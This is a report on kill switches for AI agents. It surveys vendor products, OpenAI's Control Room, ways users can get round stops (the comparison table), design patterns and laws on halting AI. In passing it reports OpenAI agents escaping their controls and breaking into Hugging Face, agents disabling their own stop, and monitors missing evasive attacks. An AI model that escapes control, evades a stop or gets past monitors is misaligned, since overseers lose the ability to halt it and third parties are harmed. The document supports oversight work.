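A kill switch is a control, usually held by a company or a provider, for halting an agent quickly and completely. It acts on something other than the model, so it can work even if the model ignores a request to stop. Several companies announced products under that name in 2026. Most cut off one part of an agent, such as its schedule or its access to a model, so they work only if the agent can't get that part another way.

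### What thirty products document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers thirty prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers chose these from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that could do most of a task on their own and change things outside the chat. Each product also had to attract wide public interest or come from a major developer. For each agent, they recorded 45 pieces of information as of the end of 2025, including how users could stop it.

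Twenty of the thirty products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. That is a better record than the same products have on safety in general, where 135 of 240 entries had no public information. Four products ran on their own with no documented stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers' only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A company with one faulty agent and twenty useful ones would have good reason to hesitate before doing either.

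Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and demos and didn't test any of the stops. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments. Some products may therefore have undocumented stops, and some documented stops may work badly. Documented stops can also be temporary, and most of the ones OpenClaw documents last only until the next reboot.

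Users also need to know that something is wrong. Twelve of the thirty products offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to step in once a task had begun.

### ServiceNow's three-day count

ServiceNow sells software that companies use for jobs such as IT support. Its agents can start automatically when a record, such as a report of a broken laptop, meets a condition that someone has set. This combination of condition and agent is called a trigger. If the condition is badly written, the same record can set off the agent again and again, and the customer pays for every run.

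ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a switch for runaway triggers. By default, it treats a trigger as runaway if at least 25 records each set it off five times in a day. A daily job checks for this and emails the people who created the trigger and the agent. If the pattern continues for three days in a row, the switch can disable the trigger, but only if an administrator has chosen "enforce" mode. The default mode only sends emails.

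Even in enforce mode, the agent will have run at least 375 times (5 × 25 × 3) before the switch acts. That may be tolerable when the harm is a larger bill, which ServiceNow designed the switch to prevent, but not when each run changes a customer's account. The switch also detects only repetition. An agent that deleted every email in an inbox once, as Summer Yue's might have done, would never reach the threshold, and neither would a trigger that processed 24 records a thousand times a day. Customers can lower the threshold, but if the check runs once a day, the agent can still keep running until the next check.

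ServiceNow's introduction to the feature says it disables the agent, but the detailed instructions cover only disabling the trigger and don't mention ending runs already in progress. There is a case for leaving the switch off by default, since a trigger can fire often for good reasons and disabling it could leave real support requests unanswered. But a customer who sees "kill switch" in a feature list may well assume it is already on.

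### Blocking access to the model

MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, stops an agent by cutting it off from its model. This method is for companies whose agents reach models through a proxy, a checkpoint that passes requests along. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* tells customers to add two sets of rules to each proxy. One flags an agent when it detects problems such as leaked personal data. The other blocks an agent, but only after a person decides to quarantine it. An administrator who quarantines an agent by mistake can restore its access in seconds.

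*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an operator can use MuleSoft's kill switch to halt one request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says that the order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it." According to its own instructions, however, the block covers only proxies where the customer has added the rule, and it requires an exact match with the identity in the agent's token. An agent that also holds a key to a model outside those proxies could carry on. MuleSoft offers the feature only for gateways that customers manage themselves.

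The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike launched an AI kill switch on November 3, 2026, but customers seem to have received less that day than the company advertised. CrowdStrike (2026) says its sensor, a monitoring program on customers' computers, terminates malicious agents and "prevents them from executing again across the organization", but adds a general warning that some of the features it discusses may be unreleased. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the switch could at first only block access to models through a connected AI gateway, a checkpoint much like MuleSoft's proxy. CrowdStrike planned to add termination on the user's machine soon but gave no date. This is consistent with a separate announcement in which CrowdStrike (2026) promises control over model access and calls it a foundation for containing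 agents more widely.

The promised version would matter more for persistent agents. If a supervisor such as launchd tried to restart the agent, the sensor would block it each time. An employee who had put OpenClaw and a watchdog on a work laptop could no longer keep it running against the security team's wishes. CrowdStrike's product may already do part of this, because SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) reports that it shuts down agents the security team hasn't approved. The kill switch is meant for approved agents that have gone wrong. *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026) reports that a person has to decide both to cut an agent off and to let it back.

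### OpenAI's 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, built for the company's own research, that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of a model in training. If it finds a problem, it can alert staff or pause the training job on its own, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse. The servers keep a temporary copy of recent permissions, so a stop can take up to 35 seconds. OpenAI wants to make stops immediate.

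The 35 seconds don't include the time someone takes to decide. In September, Scribner reported that OpenAI's staff had to pause suspicious activity unless they could identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 7 actions in 35 seconds and 360 in half an hour. The company had changed its procedures after its agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before that breach. If so, half an hour would have been quick enough.

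If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it works again. Engineers call this failing closed. An agent therefore can't escape by disabling the switch, but a fault in Control Room can also halt research that nobody wanted to stop.

According to 凤凰网, Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs but not its public services, which have separate procedures. An OpenClaw owner who uses an OpenAI model therefore gets no such button. Control Room cuts off the model's output, so a command the agent has already started, such as one that deletes the files in a folder one by one, would probably finish unless something else stopped it.

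### Always-on products that advertise safety

NVIDIA's NemoClaw limits a running agent instead of stopping it. It keeps OpenClaw inside a container that persists between sessions. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Runtime Makes OpenClaw Always-On With Built-In Safety Guardrails?* (2026), rules in the container govern the agent's outside connections, the programs it runs and its use of models. NemoClaw rechecks the rules at each restart, and the agent can't disable them. If this works as described, it addresses the concern Eykholt and colleagues raised about OpenClaw, which can normally change its own settings. NVIDIA also says operators can see the agent's status but doesn't mention a way to stop it.

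Perplexity sells consumers a more finished product, Personal Computer, which is software that runs continuously on the customer's own Mac mini and connects it to Perplexity's servers. According to The Next Web (2026), it asks for approval before sensitive actions, logs every session and has a kill switch. The Decoder's *Perplexity's "Personal Computer" promises a tireless AI agent for $200 a month* adds that customers can control it from any device, and Neowin's *Perplexity launches Personal Computer* calls the kill switch remote. A remote kill switch sounds like what Yue lacked when she had to run to her Mac mini.

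None of these reports explains what the switch stops, though. It could end the current task, disconnect the Mac mini from Perplexity or turn off the whole account, and a customer would need to know which before relying on it. MacRumors' *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac* (2026) repeats that the agent's actions are "auditable and reversible". Sorting a folder may be reversible, but sending an email that someone has already read is not. Cult of Mac objects that the kill switch and the records leave the customer to monitor the agent, which is hard to reconcile with a product for people who want to be away from the computer.

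### Five ways around a stop

The table shows how each design handles five things a user might do after someone has stopped an agent, whether to get round the stop or for an innocent reason. "Documented" means the maker has described the result or a company representative has told reporters about it. "Inferred" means the result follows from how the design works. NemoClaw has no documented stop, so its column shows whether the container's rules still apply. The table omits Perplexity because too little is public about its switch.

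| Does the stop hold if a user... | ServiceNow, enforce mode | MuleSoft | CrowdStrike, gateway block | OpenAI, Control Room | NVIDIA, container rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| restarts the process? | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes, for the same job (inferred) | Yes (documented) |
| runs a second copy? | No, if the copy has its own trigger (inferred) | Only if the copy has the same identity (inferred) | Unclear | No, if the copy is a new job (inferred) | No, if the copy is outside the container (inferred) |
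| changes model provider? | Yes (inferred) | Only if the new model's proxy has the rule (documented) | Only if a connected gateway covers the new model (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes, inside the container (inferred) |
| uses copied credentials elsewhere? | No (inferred) | No, except at the proxies (inferred) | No, except at the gateway (inferred) | No, except at OpenAI's research servers (inferred) | No (inferred) |
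| switches the agent back on? | No, and the count starts again (documented) | No, if the user has permission (documented) | No, once a person reinstates it (documented) | Unclear | There is no stop to reverse |

All of these designs remain fairly effective after a restart, which defeats many of the stops available to an OpenClaw owner. A supervisor can bring the program back, but its trigger is still disabled or its model is still out of reach. Copied credentials are the hardest problem. If someone has saved a mailbox password on another computer, an agent there can keep using it until the mail service rejects it.

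Someone also has to be able to reverse every stop, since false alarms are common. The designs differ in how much checking they require first. When someone re-enables a disabled trigger, ServiceNow treats the next day as day one, so a trigger that nobody has repaired gets another three days. AgentValet, a small company that manages agents' access, requires more checking. According to its documentation page *Suspend account*, a customer can suspend all agents at once but has to reactivate them one at a time, after confirming that each is safe. There is no "reactivate all" button, because it "would defeat the point of the kill-switch." This could be tedious with hundreds of agents, but AgentValet's support staff will reactivate them together if the customer has already checked them.

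### Saving progress so that a stop costs little

The agent in Osmani's example processes 200 documents in four hours, or one about every 72 seconds. If it saved its progress after each document, stopping it would lose at most the work on one document.

Saving an agent's place is easy when it is only reading, but harder when its actions affect other people. Suppose the owner stops the agent after it sends an email but before it records having sent it. When the agent resumes, it will find no record and send the email again. To prevent this, the program can give each email a unique number and record that number before sending. After an interruption, it looks for the number in the sent mail folder before trying again. Payment services commonly accept a similar number so that a repeated request doesn't charge a customer twice.

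A person should still decide when the agent resumes after a deliberate stop. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) includes a pause in which the agent waits for a person's approval. The experiments use LangGraph, open-source software that can keep an agent's state in a database while the agent waits.

### Restarting after a crash but not after a stop

The "stay-off" file suggested earlier for watchdogs is one way to record whether the owner wants the agent to run. A supervisor needs such a record too, and a stop command has to change it before ending the agent. Otherwise, the supervisor could restart the agent before the record changes.

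The agent must not be able to change the record. Hemingway therefore recommends keeping the switch outside the agent's program and having the program check it before every action. The post's sample code halts the agent when a flag is set to "on", but lets it keep running if the flag is missing. Control Room fails the opposite way, and Hemingway's own advice is that such controls should fail closed. The sample also stores the flag in an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts and that other programs can't normally change afterwards. Throwing the switch would then have no effect on an agent that was already running. Hemingway suggests a separate database for real use, which would solve this.

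### Credentials that lapse

Many services give a program a temporary token, which the program has to replace before it expires. A service can stop an agent by refusing to issue another token, and this also works against copies of the token on other computers. Okta, which manages logins for companies, offers this as a kill switch for agents. An administrator has to manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues the tokens, as the switch doesn't react to suspicious behaviour by itself.

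Tokens the agent already holds can keep working after the stop. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, the documentation of a smaller product, confirms that they stay valid until they expire, even after an administrator has permanently revoked the agent. An agent that acts every five seconds could take up to 720 more actions with a one-hour token, or 60 with a five-minute token. CrowdStrike also advertises short-lived credentials for agents. With short-lived tokens, though, even a brief fault in the system that issues them would stop every agent that depends on it.

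Short-lived tokens don't stop a forgotten agent if its program renews them automatically. Such an agent could keep running for years. For access to lapse, some renewals have to require a person's approval. A service could let the program renew its token every few minutes, but only for a month after the owner last approved the agent. This would work like the seven-day expiry of Claude Code's session tasks, except that it would apply wherever the agent ran, even on a rented server.

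Scribner describes a similar idea for hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that need a valid licence to run. Such a chip could stop an agent whose model runs on its owner's computer, which no model provider can do. Somebody would have to decide who issues the licences, and the think tank expects current versions of the technology would need strengthening against attempts to bypass them.

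### A stop that works from a phone

A chat message can fail if the program is busy, and a remote login can fail if the machine is overloaded, as Drew Burdick found. A more reliable phone button would change a record on a separate service, and the agent's program would check that record before each action. If the program couldn't reach the service, it would pause. The owner wouldn't have to get a message through to the Mac mini. A provider's website is a poor place for the button if the agent has a list of backup models. The button would be better placed with the program that runs the tools or the service that holds the credentials.

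Suppose the email agent from the start of this report had such a button, as well as saved progress and tokens that last ten minutes. Its owner, who is abroad, sees at 2:30 that it is archiving the wrong messages and presses "off". The agent finishes the current message, saves its place and stops. If it has frozen and never checks the record, its token expires by 2:40 and the mail service refuses its requests. The Mac installs an update and restarts at 4:00, but the supervisor finds the record set to "off" and does not restart the agent. In the morning the owner corrects the instructions and turns the agent back on without losing any of the good work. If the agent had crashed before 2:30, the supervisor would still have restarted it.

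Under this arrangement, the agent would pause whenever the home internet connection or the separate service failed, and interruptions like these make people install watchdogs. A grace period of a few minutes would prevent most of these pauses, but it would also delay a stop when the connection is down. Owners could reasonably choose a longer period for an agent that only reads data than for one that deletes it.

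### Objections to kill switches

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can do damage. If an agent moving customer records to a new database deletes the originals before writing the copies, an immediate halt could lose the records. Letting it finish its current step would prevent this, but that step may be the harmful one. Engineers can avoid much of the problem by having the agent copy the records, check the copy and only then delete the originals, so that a stop at any point leaves at worst some duplicates. Where that isn't possible, the owner needs two buttons, one to stop the agent after its current step and one to stop it immediately.

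Stopping an agent also doesn't repair what it has already done. In Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, calls a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". That limit is a good reason to also require approval for deletions and payments.

A central switch is also a security risk, because an attacker or an angry employee could use it to halt every agent in a company. MuleSoft and CrowdStrike both record who used the switch, which discourages misuse by employees but may not deter an outsider with a stolen login. It would make sense to let many people pause a single agent but require a second person's approval to halt all of the company's agents, though that person might be unavailable in an emergency.

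The switch can also fail by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's sensor crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. A program that can stop any agent on any machine could cause a similar outage if it wrongly stopped agents everywhere at once. Introducing changes on a few machines first and saving agents' progress both reduce this risk. A hospital that depends on an agent would still need a way to do the agent's work without it.

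Perhaps the most serious objection is that a switch helps only if whoever controls it can judge when to use it. Scribner reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 attacks designed to be hard to detect, it missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Ordinary mistakes should be easier to catch, but even plain ones can go unnoticed. Hemingway recounts a widely shared story of two agents that sent each other messages in a loop for eleven days while every health check looked normal, until somebody opened the bill for $47,000. At that rate, about $4,300 a day, a daily spending cap of $500 would have stopped the agents within about three hours, without anyone having to notice the problem.

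## Laws and proposals on stopping AI systems

A spending cap or a "stay-off" file works only if somebody sets it up, and for an agent on a home computer that is usually the owner. Lawmakers have begun to require that people be able to stop certain AI systems, but most of the rules assume that one company supplies the system and somebody else uses it. A user who downloads OpenClaw, connects it to a model and adds a watchdog is also doing part of the supplier's job.

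### The EU's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that the people overseeing a system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include AI for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and machinery. An organisation using a high-risk system must assign people to oversee it, and must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

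Perez finds large gaps in these rules. The Act doesn't settle who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. No public authority has power over the stop button. National authorities can force a non-compliant system off the market, but they can give the company up to fifteen working days to act.

The duty to provide a stop button doesn't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for the listed purposes and to August 2, 2028, for products.

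Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a system to stay off. The Act's introductory text mentions constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself", which would cover an agent that disabled its own stop button. A user who restarts the agent by hand is plainly not part of the system, but it is less clear whether a watchdog is. A five-minute halt would hardly serve the article's purpose, but a supplier could argue that it meets the wording.

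Suppose someone in Lyon runs an OpenClaw agent at home to sort private email. Sorting email isn't a high-risk purpose under the EU AI Act, so Article 14 doesn't require a stop button. The Act also exempts free and open-source software unless it is high-risk or falls under a few specific rules, such as the bans on certain practices. Even for a high-risk system, the duties on users don't apply to people who use it for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The owner can therefore turn off the computer's sleep mode, install a watchdog program that restarts the agent, and delete the stop command from the code without breaching Article 14.

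At a firm, whether the high-risk rules apply depends mostly on what the agent does. An agent that sorts customers' email would probably still fall outside them, but the same agent would likely be high-risk if it filtered job applications, because recruitment is on the list. If OpenClaw's developers never offered it for that purpose, the Act would treat the firm as the supplier, since the firm gave the software a new, high-risk use. From December 2027, the firm would have to provide the stop procedure itself and have someone able to use it. A watchdog that an employee copied from a website could then put the firm in breach, even if nobody there meant to weaken the stop.

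The Act can also affect the home agent through its model. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After a restriction or withdrawal, an owner with backup models would probably only need to switch to the next one on the list.

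### A US bill for the most powerful systems

The United States has no law for halting a running AI system, according to Perez. In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one, the *AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act and has four main measures.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Lieu and Moran, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, says that the Secretary of Homeland Security could, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill also calls for a graduated response framework, as Nextgov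 reports in *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The government would make rules on which technologies and companies the law covers, according to *AI Kill Switch Act*, a summary by the legislation tracker PolicyRisk.

Lieu uses the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models to argue for the bill. The government had to improvise with an export-control order, which left it nothing between "do nothing" and "a shutdown felt around the world." The argument is a good one for users too, because an order to slow a model down or block one dangerous use would interrupt far fewer people's agents than an order to withdraw it. If users' work stopped less often for reasons unrelated to them, they would also have less reason to set up backup models.

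The bill would do little about an agent that only its owner can stop. It would impose duties on companies that develop powerful models, and an order would affect only the model, leaving the owner's program, schedule and credentials unchanged. The current text also leaves out open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. In an article that his office reproduces, Ted Lieu calls these "a difficult problem", because a company can't fix copies it has already released.

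In late August, PolicyRisk listed the bill, H.R. 9917, as in committee. In October, Perez wrote that Congress had still not passed any law of this kind. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Why the UK government said no

Alex Sobel, a British Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister direct the shutdown of data centres in the UK during an AI emergency. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, helped to propose the amendment, and its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the power as a last resort. Computer Weekly reports that 11 MPs supported the amendment. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the same bill, according to TechRadar's *Lords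 call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

The UK government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" on September 11, 2026. Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* that the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government's opposition makes the proposals unlikely to become law, according to the BBC report quoted by Slashdot in *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

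That is a strong reply to people who fear a superintelligent system built abroad, but it is weaker when an agent is doing damage from a server in Manchester, because cutting the power there would stop the agent whatever happened in other countries. Closing the whole data centre, however, would also shut down thousands of other customers' machines, possibly including a hospital's. A minister would rarely need to do this, since the hosting company can usually switch off one server without touching the rest. A power to close data centres also wouldn't cover an agent running on a Mac mini in somebody's home.

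The government hasn't ruled out every such measure. A week before the rejection, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On September 8, ministers declined to back a separate bill from Sobel that would ban work on superintelligence, but they were still open to narrow measures (Figueiredo, 2026).

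In October, the UK government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause that would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Neither account mentions a power to stop a system that is already running.

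### Who can halt an agent, and who may

Perez's main argument in *The Law of Stop* is that a power to stop something is of little use without rules on how to use it. Perez asks four questions about any stop: what people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. For an escalator, the answers are simple. It has a red button, anyone may press it in an emergency, and people can see the danger without training.

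Riders also need to be reminded that the stop buttons exist. Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator buttons because it feared pranksters, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. The man trapped by an escalator near Boston in February 2026 died ten days later, and the local transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody pressed the stop button within about two minutes.

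Perez finds that an AI agent's developer, the organisation using it and the company running the infrastructure can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. The table applies this finding to the two OpenClaw agents described earlier, one at home and one at a firm.

| Where to halt the agent | Who can do it at home | Who can do it at a firm |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The provider, or the owner if the model is a downloaded one | The provider, or the firm if it controls the connection to the model |
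| The agent's program | The owner | The firm's IT staff, and often the employee who set it up |
| The accounts it uses | The owner, and the company behind each account | The firm, and the company behind each account |
| The machine | The owner, and anyone who can reach the plug | The firm, or its hosting company |

Control is less divided at home than in the general picture Perez describes. The owner can act in almost every row of the table, so their difficulties are mostly distance, speed and restarts. Other people can do very little. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. A physical switch on the oven would solve this, and a guest or neighbour could use it too.

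Sometimes the victim can stop the part of an attack that reaches it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could do this because it had a security team, but few people who receive unwanted email from an agent have one.

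### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Perez also studied past cases of harm using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported incidents. Perez used 80 of the 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version to develop the method. Two language-model systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each independently classified the other 1,400. Perez set aside 187 in which the AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

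In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. In one, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is over as a stop.

Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organisations, such as a developer withdrawing a product. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut off 34 systems. Only 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear "kill switch".

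Perez then considered whether the AI system could have been stopped in the other 972 cases. In 340, a way to stop it was available but nobody used it. The remaining 632 lacked something needed to stop it, which in 506 cases was legal or institutional authority, not technology. Perez concludes that for most harms, stopping AI is more a legal problem than a technical one.

That conclusion doesn't apply to agents. The technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that acted over many steps with little supervision. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots. The study therefore provides very little evidence about programs like OpenClaw, which became popular only a few months before Perez's version of the database.

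The method has other limits, most of which Perez acknowledges. The database contains only reported incidents, and an owner who stops an agent before it does harm rarely tells a reporter. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 harder cases where the models had agreed and changed five. The share of legal gaps also depends on the choice to count deepfakes and similar content as lacking a law, when one could equally say they lack a reliable filter.

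The study also doesn't measure whether users undo stops. Its six categories describe what stopped a system, if anything did, and none covers a stop that somebody later reversed. If an owner killed an agent and a supervisor program restarted it a second later, the agent could count as stopped or not, depending on how the news report described it. Summer Yue's run to her Mac mini doesn't fit the categories neatly either, because it involved neither a company withdrawing a product nor a cut-off inside the system.

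Perez's theory treats human resistance as an old problem, since courts have long dealt with people who evade orders, and a machine that works against its own stop as the new one. A watchdog falls between the two. A person wrote it, usually with no order to evade and no wish to resist anyone, but it restarts the agent after every later stop without any decision by the person or the model. Existing law may have trouble with this because much of it depends on what somebody knew or intended.

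### Few binding duties, and none about coming back

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI systems. Thirteen of the 40 are US state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one entry would make it seven out of 28. Only three of the seven deal with halting a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law on information technology, and Vietnam's AI law.

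The Korean law comes closest to covering a persistent agent at home, because its shutdown power extends to users. The head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Those ordered to do so can refuse only with good cause. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, since the power is spread across the whole government and no institution exists to exercise it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets government agencies demand the same.

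None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again. For a persistent agent, the missing rule on restarting is probably the most serious gap, because an owner could obey a shutdown order and still have the agent running again after the next reboot.

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), isn't law, but it goes further on what should follow a stop. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including Summer Yue. A companion report lists interruptibility among its ten principles for managing agents. It makes whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsible for reversing the agent's effects.

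At a firm, that would often be the IT department or a cloud company, which can restore files from a backup. At home, it would be the owner, which seems fair because the owner chose to run the agent there. But the owner may have no backup and can't recall an email that a stranger has read. The principle works best if the person responsible prepares for mistakes, for instance by having the agent move files to a folder instead of deleting them. Bengio and colleagues also accept that no single party can make agents safe and that open-source projects share the responsibility with developers, deployers and cloud companies.

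### May people run their own agents as they like?

The Free Software Foundation, which has campaigned for users' control of software since the 1980s, begins its list of essential freedoms with the freedom "to run the program as you wish, for any purpose". On this view, an owner who sets an agent to restart after every exit is configuring their own property, and nobody else should have a say.

There are good reasons to leave personal agents out of these laws. An agent that reads a folder of notes and writes a morning summary can waste its owner's money but do little other harm, and people are already free to waste their money. To check whether an agent on a home computer has a working off-switch, an official would need access to the home or the computer. A switch that a company or government could use remotely would also give attackers a way to turn off people's machines. And a rule against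 agents that run all the time would affect the many owners who only want a morning summary.

The argument is much weaker when an agent can send messages, spend money or change records that belong to others. In the earlier numerical example, an owner whose off-switch spoiled 30% of the good runs gained 0.7 per run by removing it, while other people, who never agreed to this, lost 3. Freedom to run a program doesn't normally include freedom to impose its mistakes on strangers, which is a reason to place some duty on someone.

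The makers of agent software could do the most with the least effort. Many owners seem to lose an off-switch as a side effect of some other setting. A default that keeps an agent off after a reboot if its owner had stopped it would protect them without requiring them to learn anything. Owners of open-source agents could remove this default, so a legal duty to include it would achieve less but also restrict their freedom very little. The duty would burden volunteer developers, who might stop publishing their work if they faced fines. To avoid this, a law could apply the duty only to companies that sell or host agents and let volunteer projects choose whether to follow a published standard.

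Hosting companies, model providers and email services can stop an agent when its owner won't. Lawmakers have put duties on intermediaries like these before. Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, who doesn't need a court order. A similar rule could let people report a harmful agent to the service it uses. Forty-eight hours would be too long, since an agent that acts every five seconds could take 34,560 actions before the deadline. It would be better to require the service to pause the agent within an hour and then review the case properly. Some people would file false reports, perhaps to halt a competitor's shop, so the rule would need a quick appeal and a penalty for abuse, like the fines London's railways already impose on people who set off an emergency system without reasonable cause.

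Without such a rule, a service can try to block the agent itself and go to court if that fails. In 2000, a US court ordered a company to keep its automated crawler off eBay after eBay's own technical blocks failed. A later legal dispute between LinkedIn and a firm that collected its users' data lasted more than five years. Perez expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from cases like these, but a lawsuit offers little immediate help to someone whose inbox is filling up.

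Responsibility could also fall on the owner, who chose what the agent can reach. Requiring every owner to maintain a certified off-switch would be hard to enforce and pointless for most agents. Making owners pay for the harm their agents do to others would give them a reason to keep a working off-switch while leaving them free to configure their machines. A court could ask whether the owner had a way to stop the agent, whether it stayed stopped, and whether anyone being harmed could reach the owner. This works only if the victim can identify the owner. Traceable identity is another of the ten principles in the Singapore companion report. For agents that write to strangers, including the owner's contact details at the bottom of each message would be a simple first step.
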